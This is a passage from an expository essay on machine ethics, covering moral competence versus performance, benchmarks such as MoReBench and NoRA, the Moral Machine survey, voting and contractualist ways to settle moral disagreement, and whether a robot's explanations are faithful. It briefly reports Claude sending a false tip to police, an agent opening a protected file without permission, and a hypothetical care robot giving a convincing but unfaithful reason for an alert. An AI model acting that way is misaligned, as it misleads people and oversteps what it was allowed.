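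The position still raises some questions about moral status. Lazar thinks a being needs normative competence, among other things, to be a person, meaning someone who has rights and can be wronged. If moral competence and the ability to choose and revise one's own aims were together enough for personhood, a company that had built a morally competent system would have to decide whether it may withhold that ability. He leaves that question open.

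### Claude's constitution

Lazar's main example of the approach in a commercial product is Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. He took the company's early work on "constitutional AI" as a sign that language models could reason about morality well enough to improve their own behaviour. Anthropic later replaced its first constitution, which he calls eclectic and a bit silly, with a long text known as the "soul document", now the basis for Claude's behaviour. He thinks any such document for agents will have to be more like a guide to life than a content moderation policy. He also thinks Anthropic relies more on open-ended moral reasoning than OpenAI, whose approach he finds more legalistic.

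He noticed the difference when he asked both companies' models to help him find forum posts by people who wanted to get around unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's Codex simply refused. Claude was also reluctant, but it explained why and became less reluctant when he answered its concerns. A model that responds to reasons should behave like this, since his answers removed the grounds for refusing. A dishonest explanation could also persuade such a model, so the value of this openness depends on how well the model judges what people tell it.

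Lazar suspects that the constitution also contributed to the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because people could trust the agent across a wide range of tasks. That is weak evidence, because a programming agent can succeed by being good at programming, and nobody has compared two otherwise identical models trained with and without the constitution.

### Performance without competence

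Good answers show a model's moral performance but not its moral competence. Suppose two programs recommend the same patient for a donated kidney, one because she would gain the most from it and the other because her file resembles those of earlier recipients. The two recommendations are equally good, but only the first program gives the hospital any reason to rely on its next recommendation.

Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues drew this distinction for language models in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, they argue that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. They also explain why competence is hard to measure.

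One obstacle is that models have probably read the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them, so a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem. Haas and her colleagues therefore want new questions on which imitation would produce wrong answers. One of them, described in *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, concerns a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case looks like incest because the child would be the son's half-sibling, but the usual objections to incest mostly do not apply. A model that only matched the case to familiar ones might condemn it anyway.

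Models are also brittle, so small changes in how someone asks a question can change the answer a great deal. In one study the roadmap cites, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to write a short reply or pick from a list.

Another difficulty is that many considerations affect a moral verdict at once. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not if the lie keeps her surprise party secret, and it makes no difference whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday. Researchers can use such cases to test a model by changing one detail at a time and checking whether its answer changes when the party is added but not when the day is changed.

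The last obstacle is that moral standards vary between cultures and kinds of situation, and clever questions do not help with this. Haas and her colleagues suggest that researchers may need a worldwide effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

May does not believe current models are morally competent, although he thinks future ones might be. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that some people reserve "moral competence" for beings capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Language models lack moral competence in that sense. Lazar's sense is less demanding, so someone can deny that a model cares about anyone and still agree with him about what it can recognise.

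### Judging a machine by its conduct

Matthew Brophy, who proposed ten criteria for language models in morally significant roles, thinks people should ask for less. He assumes the models understand nothing and would judge them by what they do. He also holds that five traditional criteria for artificial moral agents suited older programs built from explicit rules but no longer fit.

| Traditional criterion | Brophy's reason for dropping it | His replacement |
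|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | Nobody can locate a reason among billions of numerical settings | Partial transparency: some useful insight into how the system reached a decision |
| Explainability | A model may compose its explanation after the decision | An explanation that is morally sound, even if the model composed it afterwards |
| Predictability | Hard cases need flexibility | Moral concordance: behaviour within the range that people could defend |
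| Ethical consistency | Applying a rule the same way everywhere ignores context | Normative integrity: lasting commitment to stated values |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace an output to one person's intention | Trustworthiness: a record that justifies relying on the system |

Brophy does not replace explainability with a separate criterion, because he treats sound explanations as part of partial transparency. The other six criteria are sensitivity to context, awareness of reasonable disagreement, resilience against attack, openness to correction, the ability to work without constant supervision, and moral imagination. He illustrates the last with *Huckleberry Finn*, Mark Twain's novel about a boy who helps a man escape from slavery. A model trained on texts of the period might condemn the boy. Brophy would like a model that could identify what was wrong with those texts, but he calls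 this an aspiration. He also says that nobody yet has precise measures for several of the criteria.

Critics may call such a system a moral fake. Brophy accepts the comparison with an actor who plays a virtuous person, provided the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He adds that people, too, often decide by intuition and find their reasons later. Lazar, writing in another context, partly answers this second point by observing that courts, neighbours and other outside checks limit human incoherence. A machine may not be subject to the same checks.

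Reliability is a harder condition for the actor to meet than it looks. An audience that sees an actor behave well while following a script learns little about what he would do without one. Brophy wants machines to handle new situations, so he also needs evidence of how they would behave in those situations. If Haas and her colleagues are right that competence is the best such evidence, a hospital that cares only about good conduct still has a practical reason to find out what its robot responds to.

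### How researchers have tested moral reasoning

Most tests of language models' moral abilities were not designed to show whether the models respond to moral reasons. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated these abilities. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 (75%) compared a model's judgements with a reference treated as correct. Only 33 (48%) asked the model to justify its verdicts, and 10 (15%) considered whether a verdict that differed from the reference might still be reasonable. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. All but eight papers used problems that a person would face, which limits what they can show about robots.

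A high score for matching verdicts may mean little. *Discerning What Matters*, an earlier study by the same group, gives an example from arithmetic. Many people believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat this mistake, so its accuracy would not show that it was good at mathematics.

*MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning instead. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, the model advises a person, for example on whether to force down a bad meal that a friend has cooked. In others, the model must act for itself, as when a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases, between 20 and 49 for each. Every criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to –3 (critically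 harmful). Another language model decides which criteria an answer meets. An answer gets 100 if it meets all the criteria with positive weights and none with negative weights, and 0 if it does the opposite.

The best models scored about 75. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this score understates the models' ability. The experts had listed everything a good analysis might mention, while the models had written ordinary answers, and even a good answer leaves some things out. A check by MoReBench's makers supports this. Experts wrote answers of about 500 words to 30 of the cases, aiming for high quality, and these averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 on a formula whose maximum is 1.

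Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write criteria, as the experts had done. On 100 cases, the lists by three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the weighted content of the experts' lists. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68.2 to 71.9.

The researchers also found that many of the experts' criteria didn't follow MoReBench's instructions to list points that most good answers would include. Some combined several demands or required a particular line of argument. One language model rewrote 44% of the criteria to make them more general, and a second reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

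These results show that the original scores were a poor measure of moral ignorance, but they are weaker evidence of skill. Mistral 7B, a small model, captured 85.7% of the experts' content, while the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 83.6%. Either small models can already identify most of what matters in such cases, as Zhu and Lazar conclude, or the comparison is too lenient to separate good lists from mediocre ones. A long list is also more likely than an essay to mention whatever an expert had in mind. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it, or whether a model reached its judgement for the right sort of reasons.

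### When the description does the moral work

All these cases come as written summaries, and whoever writes a summary has already done much of the moral thinking. *Discerning What Matters* describes how the writer keeps the facts that matter and leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture. Words such as "steal" and "save" indicate what is at stake, and a closing question shows that there is a dilemma. Readers also assume that whatever remains is there for a reason. Snoswell and colleagues call this moral packaging, and found only one paper in their survey that gave models a raw stream of information instead.

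This makes the charge of imitation more serious. A model could do well on cases that have been summarized for it by responding to moral vocabulary, which would be a proxy of the kind that Véliz expects to fail. A robot in a hospital ward gets no such summary and has to notice for itself that a patient has stopped eating.

The same study tested six models with and without the packaging. In the first experiment, the models and members of the public analysed 12 published cases, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without being told who wrote them. No model did worse than the public on any of five skills, which included spotting the relevant facts, weighing them and reaching a conclusion. GPT-4o did best at spotting relevant facts, with an estimated 58% chance of beating the human answer.

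The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases, with morally loaded words removed and the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at spotting the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating the human answer was 41%. The models remained about as good as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

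The second set of cases was both new and noisy, and either or both could have caused the drop. Models may have done better on the first set partly because they had seen those cases in training. Twelve cases are also very few, and all six models are now old.

Lazar reports a larger study that separates the two causes better. His group generated more than 4,000 cases, covering different moral concerns and areas of life, and kept 1,000 that passed its quality checks. Models listed the morally relevant facts in each case, then did so again after the researchers added distractions such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat. The two lists largely agreed, although a tiny model did very badly. Lazar concludes that spotting moral facts in written cases "basically seems solved", but allows that the test may be too easy.

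The study is good evidence that noise alone no longer keeps strong models from noticing the relevant facts. But it compared each model's answers with its own earlier answers, so a model that overlooked the same fact both times would look perfectly stable. A model may also notice the same facts each time and still reach a different verdict because something irrelevant affects how it weighs them. Zhu and Lazar cite research by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%.

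### What a robot would see

Video leaves more of the situation for the model to interpret, and it is closer to what a physical robot has to work from. *EgoNormia* (2025) shows models short first-person clips of everyday life and asks them to choose the most appropriate next action from a list. According to Zhu and Lazar, the best models of the time did far worse than people.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, object that a list of options again does part of the model's task for it, and that some of the answers marked correct are doubtful. In one clip a person is mowing a lawn, and the marked answer is to rake up the cuttings, which can wait until the mowing is finished. In their own test, a model is given about five seconds of video and no options, and has to list the visible facts, the reasons they give, and the actions those reasons support. Several actions can count as reasonable.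 People spent 30 to 45 minutes annotating each of 190 clips, and a language model annotated another 1,230.

Each answer gets three scores between 0 and 1, for finding the reasonable actions (*A*), finding the relevant facts (*F*), and connecting the right facts and reasons to each action (*S*). The overall score is (*A* × *F* × *S*)^(1/3), so one low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. An answer that scores 0.9 for facts, 0.9 for connections and 0.1 for actions gets 0.43 overall instead of 0.63.

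GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models, at 0.385. Models were usually best at finding facts and worst at finding the full range of reasonable actions. In a badminton clip, the person filming holds out the shuttlecock to a nearby player. One model recognised the game but missed what was happening between the two people. It proposed serving the shuttlecock over the net and justified this with general remarks about keeping a rally going.

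The low scores do not show that models behave badly, because the annotators did not list every reasonable action, and a model loses marks for a good one they left out. When three people each proposed an action for 30 of the clips, their average match with the annotations was 0.257, while the models' averages on the full set ranged from 0.281 to 0.386 when they simply named an action. The comparison is rough because the people and the models worked under different conditions, but it makes it hard to claim that people are clearly better at this task.

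Much of the test also concerns ordinary good sense, such as how to mow a lawn, so it measures a grasp of social and practical norms more than the ability to make hard moral choices. The five-second clips were chosen because somebody is about to decide something, whereas a robot would have to notice for itself when a decision was needed.

Lazar suggests testing models on records of real agents at work. Researchers would pick records in which something morally important happened, have people identify the relevant facts, and check whether a model could find them unaided. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would be a good test case, because nobody had described that task to the model as a moral one.

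## How a robot should act when people disagree about morality

A robot could notice every morally relevant fact and still face people who disagree about what it should do. Suppose a patient refuses the medicine a care robot brings her. Her son wants the robot to alert a doctor, but her nurse wants it to respect the refusal.

Suppose a patient refuses a dose of her medicine. If her son thinks missing it is dangerous and her nurse thinks it is harmless, they disagree about a fact, and a pharmacist can probably settle it. But they may agree on the facts and both care about the patient's health and freedom, yet weigh the two differently. They may also disagree about what morality is. The son might believe that the right action is whatever makes people's lives go best, and the nurse that others must respect a refusal whatever the consequences. The patient's sister might think neither belief can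 be true, because moral talk only expresses feelings. Better information may not end a dispute about values or about morality itself. Philosophers call a moral disagreement reasonable if it persists among informed people who argue in good faith.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, explains why moral disagreements are especially hard for a machine to handle. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, the machine can treat their opinions as evidence, or ignore them if it has the opening hours. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, neither is mistaken, so the machine should look for a fair compromise. Emma and Fred would both enjoy a holiday, but Emma thinks they have a duty to give the money they would spend on it to charity, and Fred thinks they don't. The machine could treat their views as evidence of the moral truth, look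 for a compromise, or apply a moral principle whatever they think. Robinson calls these epistemic, compromise and moral solutions, and finds that researchers have proposed all three without saying much about why theirs is the right kind.

### What a machine's moral judgement could be

Whether a machine could find a moral truth depends on what moral judgements are, a question studied in metaethics. Frank and Klincewicz (2016) argue in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* that what engineers can hope to build depends on how they answer this question.

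Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong independently of what anyone thinks. If they are correct, the son or the nurse is mistaken, and a machine might reveal which. Frank and Klincewicz compare such a machine to a microscope. It might detect moral facts that people miss because of their biases, such as the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number grows. But people could check its answers only against their own considered judgements. If it gave a surprising answer, they would not know whether it had detected a moral fact or malfunctioned.

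Frank and Klincewicz do not discuss relativism. On the version Robinson mentions, what is moral depends on a culture's practices, so two people from different cultures can make opposite judgements and both be right. A robot's moral judgement would then describe the standards of some culture. If the patient, her son and her nurse grew up in different countries, somebody would have to decide whose standards the robot should use, because relativism does not settle that.

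The sister's view is a simple form of expressivism, which holds that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts. Frank and Klincewicz mostly discuss it under the broader term "non-cognitivism". It explains why people can agree on every fact and still disagree morally. But it doesn't easily explain sentences such as "if stealing is wrong, then stealing bread is wrong", which a person can accept without expressing any disapproval of stealing. If expressivism is true, a machine without attitudes can't make moral judgements of its own, though it could still predict the judgements people would make.

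Engineers can build a simulation of this kind whichever theory is true, and Frank and Klincewicz consider it more realistic than a moral microscope. They suggest starting with a machine whose moral judgements have the form of beliefs but need not match any moral reality or move the machine to act. They admit that being easy to build does not make a theory true. Metaethics also doesn't settle how to handle the dispute over the medicine. If there are no moral facts, compromise may be the only solution that makes sense. But Robinson points out that even if there are moral facts, the morally right way to settle a dispute might be a fair compromise.

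### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to find out what people want from a machine that makes moral choices was the Moral Machine, a website that researchers opened in June 2016. It showed visitors a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone. For example, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill its three passengers. Each session had 13 dilemmas, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred in each.

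*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions, from 233 countries and territories, about whom a car should spare. The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned the characters: their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were people or pets. The other three were whether the car had to swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other factors, a young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's.

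The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were. This produced a Western group (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern group (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern group (Latin America, France and some territories with French ties). The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern group, which also had stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people.

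These figures record what people want, but they do not show how a car ought to behave. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Respondents also tended to spare executives over homeless people, and the preference for high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Few people would tell a homeless man's family that the car chose correctly because most visitors to a website would have done the same. Someone who defends the choice still needs to say why it is justified.

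Awad and colleagues largely agree. They write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main authority on policy, but governments that ignore them should expect a backlash when a car kills a child. The results are useful but limited evidence of what people will tolerate, because the respondents were volunteers and the dilemmas assumed that the car knew everyone's age and exactly who would die.

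Other researchers tried to turn people's judgements into decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues used the website's data in a 2018 system that learned people's ethical opinions and settled new dilemmas by a simulated vote. Another group asked people which characteristics should give a patient priority for a donated kidney, and used the answers to adjust a program that matches donors with patients. Lazar later dismissed training machines on verdicts about such dilemmas as worse than other "obviously ludicrous" proposals from early machine ethics. But collecting people's judgements is now a standard part of building AI, because companies train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

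### Relying on ethicists or on a theory

Susan Anderson's medical program learned from cases on which specialists agreed. In the Inquirer's *The promise of ethical machines*, she wrote that machines should act autonomously only where ethicists agree about what is acceptable. She feared that people would otherwise turn against all autonomous machines.

This is sensible when people are deciding which jobs to give a robot, but it does not tell the robot what to do in a disputed case. If ethicists disagree about whether to alert a doctor, they also disagree about whether to stay silent, and the robot has to do one or the other. It could hand the decision to a member of staff, but the patient may object to anyone being told about the refusal. Robinson therefore treats the search for agreement as a first step that reduces the number of disputes, after which designers need another method for those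 that remain.

The designers could instead choose the moral theory they think most likely to be true and have the robot follow it. If they chose correctly and described the theory precisely enough, nobody could improve on the result. Robinson found hardly anyone who recommends this, because the designers may well be wrong and would be imposing their view on everyone else. The method also ignores how sure the designers are and how much is at stake. Suppose their credence (degree of belief from 0 to 1) is 0.6 in a theory that puts autonomy first and 0.4 in one that puts welfare first. The robot would respect every refusal, even one that would be a catastrophe according to the welfare theory.

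To avoid this, a robot can give weight to both theories. The researcher Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that designers should make machines uncertain about morality, since people are. The most popular rule for acting under such uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The robot multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. In the case of the refused medicine, the scores might be:

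| Option | Autonomy view (credence 0.6) | Welfare view (credence 0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the refusal | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Alert a doctor | 0 | 20 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8 |

The robot alerts a doctor because more is at stake under the welfare view, even though the designers think the autonomy view is more likely to be true.

But whoever put the two theories on one scale chose the 20. Halving all the welfare view's scores leaves its ranking of the options unchanged, but alerting a doctor then totals 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than the other option's 6. The result changes when the welfare view's top score falls below 15. Comparing the original 10 and 20 is like comparing a price in dollars with one in pounds without an exchange rate, which neither theory provides.

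An obvious remedy, scoring options on the same range under every theory, say from 0 to 10, makes the stakes irrelevant when two theories disagree about two options. The robot again always follows the theory its designers think more likely.

A robot could get its credences from the people its decision affects, by treating their opinions as evidence. Robinson doubts that a crowd is a good guide to moral truth. If ethics resembles physics, a poll might produce a "folk morality" as inaccurate as most people's ideas about physics. People who disagree morally also often disagree about what would count as evidence, unlike people who disagree about whether the cinema is open.

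### Putting it to a vote

A vote can be a fair way to reach a decision when people cannot agree, even if it doesn't show who is right. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's judgements into one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers already combine judgements, but badly. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the first to produce answers that the second rates highly. This method assumes that one correct set of ratings lies behind everyone's judgements, so it treats disagreement as noise. Developers who used an explicit voting rule would at least know how they were settling disagreements.

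They would then have to choose the rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could apply to the patient's medicine:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accept | Ask again | Alert |
| 4 | Accept | Alert | Ask again |
| 9 | Ask again | Alert | Accept |
| 4 | Alert | Accept | Ask again |
| 2 | Alert | Ask again | Accept |

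The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Alerting a doctor wins with 25 points, against 24 for asking again and 20 for accepting the refusal. Instant runoff eliminates alerting a doctor, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its six votes to those voters' next choices. Accepting the refusal then beats asking again by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Most voters prefer accepting to asking again, asking again to alerting, and alerting to accepting, so the majorities form a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest majority, the 12 to 11 for accepting over asking again, and asking again wins. The same votes therefore produce a different winner under each rule.

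No perfect rule exists for combining people's moral rankings. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He required that if everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places it higher, and that the order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. He proved that the only rules that satisfy both conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Designers usually give up the second condition, so adding an option can change the order of the others.

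Listing nearly identical options separately can change the result of a vote. This matters for language models, which can produce many nearly identical answers. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If the two floors of the Chinese restaurant are listed separately and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with the most first choices. Some voting rules resist this, but the Borda count does not, and some standard ways of training language models implicitly use it.

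Voters can also misreport their views. Someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, and expects two others to give it 6, can bring the average down from 5 to 4 by rating it 0. Using the median (the middle rating) removes this incentive here, because the median is 6 either way.

A different problem arises when people vote on reasons as well as outcomes. Suppose a robot should alert a doctor only if the patient is confused and the danger is serious, and three judges consider her case:

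| | Is she confused? | Is the danger serious? | Alert a doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge two | Yes | No | No |
| Judge three | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge's views are consistent, the majority's are not. Most judges think that she is confused and most think that the danger is serious, yet most reject the alert. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A robot that follows the vote on the alert will stay silent, but it can't justify its silence by the majority's views on the two conditions, because those support sending the alert. If it follows the votes on the two conditions, it can explain its decision coherently, but it will send an alert that two of the three judges oppose. Someone has to decide in advance whether the robot should follow the votes on the conditions or the vote on the alert.

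*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys this field and describes conditions under which common training methods provably violate reasonable requirements for combining judgements. Better rules can avoid some of these failures, but they do not determine who should vote or why the losers should accept the result. According to Lazar's research group, MINT, a 2025 article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argues more broadly that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions provide neither enough reason to believe a model's controversial moral outputs nor enough political legitimacy to impose them.

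### Terms that everyone could accept

Contractualists try to supply the missing justification by arguing that a decision is fair if it follows from terms that everyone affected could accept, whatever their moral outlook. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI, not to identify the true ones. One possibility he considers is human rights, if people around the world support them, even for different reasons. Another comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. Someone who might turn out to be the patient, the son or the nurse has no reason to favour any of them.

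Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, puts more weight on how principles are chosen. He objects that telling an AI system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when several people are involved and fails to justify its conduct to the people it affects. He would have AI follow principles chosen through fair processes, and these principles could vary with the setting.

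Lazar takes a similar view of very powerful AI, which he compares to the state. Liberals do not want a government to impose one religion or philosophy, however admirable, because citizens who reject it would have to live under it. They want the government to justify its actions in terms that citizens with different outlooks cannot reasonably reject, a standard called public reason. Lazar would hold a superintelligent system to this standard. The alternative is a "loving machine god" with its own full account of the good, which he thinks would be terrifying for anyone who does not share that account. He applies a related idea to current models. Most tests of their moral abilities assume that questions have right answers, but his group tests whether an answer is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range.

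A drawback, he thinks, is that the acceptable range includes views that are permissible but unpleasant, such as the view that people owe each other nothing except to leave each other alone. Society tolerates people who hold this view, but it may want more from a very capable machine, and a care robot that acted on it would be a poor one.

Contractualism also has a practical problem, since a robot cannot assemble everyone affected each time a patient refuses a pill. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that machines approximate the agreement people would reach, and spend more effort on it when more is at stake. In one of their definitions, the ideal agreement is the arrangement with the highest product of everyone's gains over having no agreement. This favours arrangements from which everyone gains something worthwhile.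 If two patients share a robot, a schedule that gives them gains of 4 and 4 has a product of 16, while one that gives them 9 and 1 has a product of 9, although its total is higher.

A robot could approximate this agreement in several ways. It could bring the people together, simulate their negotiation, or apply a rule that records what people have agreed in similar cases. The robot estimates the product of gains each method would achieve, makes a deduction for the time, money and computing it would use, and chooses the method with the highest result. Rules are therefore shortcuts, and when a rule stops serving its purpose, the robot can go back to simulating or holding a negotiation. If a town bans noise after ten at night but every neighbour has agreed to a New Year's party, a robot that understands the ban as a substitute for the neighbours' agreement can see that the ban does not apply.

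Levine and colleagues tested this on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In half the cases, following the usual rule gave the best result. In the other half, breaking it would have benefited everyone, including the person it protected. Models told to apply rules used little computing but often failed the cases where breaking the rule was better. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both kinds of case but wrote far more. Models told to choose a method to suit the case fell in between on both accuracy and computing used.

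The researchers set the correct answers themselves, based on what a negotiation would produce. The experiment therefore shows that models can reason in the way the theory recommends. It is not evidence that the owners of the files would agree, and a model that misjudges what a colleague would accept has opened the file without permission.

Hypothetical agreement is a weak basis for a robot's moral rules, because it doesn't bind people as a real agreement does, and people disagree about what they would agree to. In Robinson's example, people behind a veil of ignorance might choose driverless cars that minimise harm and give their passengers no priority. Actual buyers may want cars that protect passengers first, and they can ask why an imaginary choice should override their real one.

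Bargaining also favors the stronger side, because people with poor alternatives accept poor terms. A patient who depends on one hospital might agree to almost anything it proposed, and both would still gain from the agreement. Levine and colleagues note that their approach could use a different standard, such as what nobody could reasonably reject. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a version based on impartial deliberation, which should give the stronger side less advantage.

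Sometimes a real agreement is easy to get. On a day when the patient is well, the nurse can ask her when she would want the robot to call a doctor. Her answer won't cover every situation, but it is a better guide than a simulation of her.

### Letting users choose the outlook

Asking the patient is a small example of steerability, which means letting users choose the values a machine acts on. If reasonable people disagree, each could have a robot that follows their own moral outlook, without having to settle the disagreement. This works well when a choice mainly affects the person who makes it. For example, a vegetarian's shopping agent can leave out meat without troubling anyone.

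Letting the user decide how a robot should act works less well when the robot affects several people. A patient might want her robot to respect her refusals, while her son wants it to protect her health. Letting the user decide can't settle this until someone determines which of them is the user. If the son bought the robot, a rule that favours the owner would let him impose his morality on his mother.

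Levine and colleagues think that an agent should be only "reasonably" steerable. It should not seriously or permanently harm others for its user, or prevent other people's agents from achieving their goals. The second limit is too strict if taken literally, since it would forbid an agent to book the last table in a restaurant when another agent wanted it. They propose that the agent estimate what everyone affected could accept. That is a reasonable way to set the limit, but people who disagree about morality may also disagree about where it should be.

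Each group, rather than each individual, could have its own system. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. But a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and separate systems would still have to interact, possibly with conflicting goals.

### Choosing a method that people can challenge

People who disagree about a moral question may also disagree about how to settle it. In Robinson's example, they dispute whether the law should require seat belts, and then whether a vote is the right way to decide. A machine could treat their views on voting as evidence, or hold a vote on whether to vote, but its designers must still make an initial choice that is neither certain nor acceptable to everyone. Robinson recommends the choice with the least moral risk, which depends on how likely the choice is to be wrong and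 how bad the mistake would be. Holding a vote by inferring people's views on health care from their Amazon purchases would be riskier than carefully using the views of moral philosophers, but a vote based on better information might be safer.

This is good advice, but people also judge moral risk by their own moral views. Someone who is sure that autonomy comes first will see little risk in a robot that always respects refusals. A defensible method must therefore give people reasons to accept even decisions they think are wrong.

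The hospital should therefore use a fair procedure to set the robot's policy. Patients and staff should have a say as well as the manufacturer. The hospital should decide in advance how to count their views and whether they will vote on conditions or on outcomes, so that the people who lose can see that nobody chose the method to defeat them.

The hospital should also publish the range of actions open to the robot. For example, it might let the robot accept a refusal, ask again later or alert a doctor, but forbid it to hide the medicine in food, lie about it or tell the family without permission. Within that range, the robot could follow the patient's earlier instructions. People who disagree about the best action may still agree that each permitted action is tolerable, and a patient who knows the range can predict what the robot might do. A score of 8 to 6 then decides only between actions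 the hospital has already accepted, so an error in the scale does less damage.

Finally, people need a way to appeal the robot's actions to someone who can reverse the decision or change the policy. This reduces moral risk under any theory, because a mistake that people can correct usually does less harm than one they can't. But an appeal won't make the doctor forget what the robot reported or undo the effects of a missed dose, so when there is time, the robot should ask again rather than take either course. The patient also needs to be able to find out why the robot sent an alert, or she can't properly contest it.

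## Whether a machine's reasons can be checked

If a care robot alerts a doctor and the patient wants to contest that decision, she can ask whether competent judges, such as doctors and ethicists, accept it. She can also ask whether the reasons the robot gave support the decision, and whether those reasons produced it. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives produced the decision.

An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Suppose the patient has refused her heart medicine for two days, and the robot tells her that it alerted a doctor because another missed dose could cause a stroke. Three cardiologists agree that the alert was right and the reason was good. But the robot learned when to send alerts from the ward's old records, in which nurses mostly called a doctor for patients whose relatives had complained, and her son complained last week. The man in the next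 bed has refused the same medicine for just as long, but nobody visits him, and the robot sends no alert. The danger of a stroke justified her alert but played no part in the robot's decision. The cardiologists could not have discovered this from the explanation alone, and would have had to find out how the robot makes its decisions or compare her case with his.

If the robot had told her that it sent the alert because her son complained, its explanation would have been faithful, but the reason would have been poor. A hospital therefore has to check both how good a reason is and whether the robot acted on it.

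### Agreement with ethicists

The Andersons tried to measure whether competent judges accept a machine's decisions. After MedEthEx, they built a more general program that helps ethicists enter cases from any field and derives principles from their verdicts. To evaluate it, they devised an Ethical Turing Test (Anderson and Anderson 2014, *GenEth*). Turing had proposed in 1950 judging whether a machine can think by whether its written answers pass for a person's. In the Andersons' version, a machine and an ethicist answer the same moral questions, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's.

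The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of decision: reminding patients to take medicine, responding to refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and taking over from a driver. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) agreed with the program's. On each question, most of them agreed with it. They disagreed with the program most often about refusals of treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx had handled.

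These figures overstate the program's performance. About 60% of the questions were cases it had learned from, and one of the five ethicists, who worked on the project, agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The Andersons expected a higher score if they reworded the questions to bring out the ethically relevant features. They were probably right, but the ethicists would then have had less to work out for themselves.

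Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to testing a machine's morality by whether its answers match people's. Such a test rewards imitation, so a machine can pass it by deception or with poor reasoning. Imitation may also keep a machine from acting better than the people it copies. Arnold and Scheutz want designers to build machines that represent norms explicitly and reason from them openly, so that people can verify in advance how a machine will behave.

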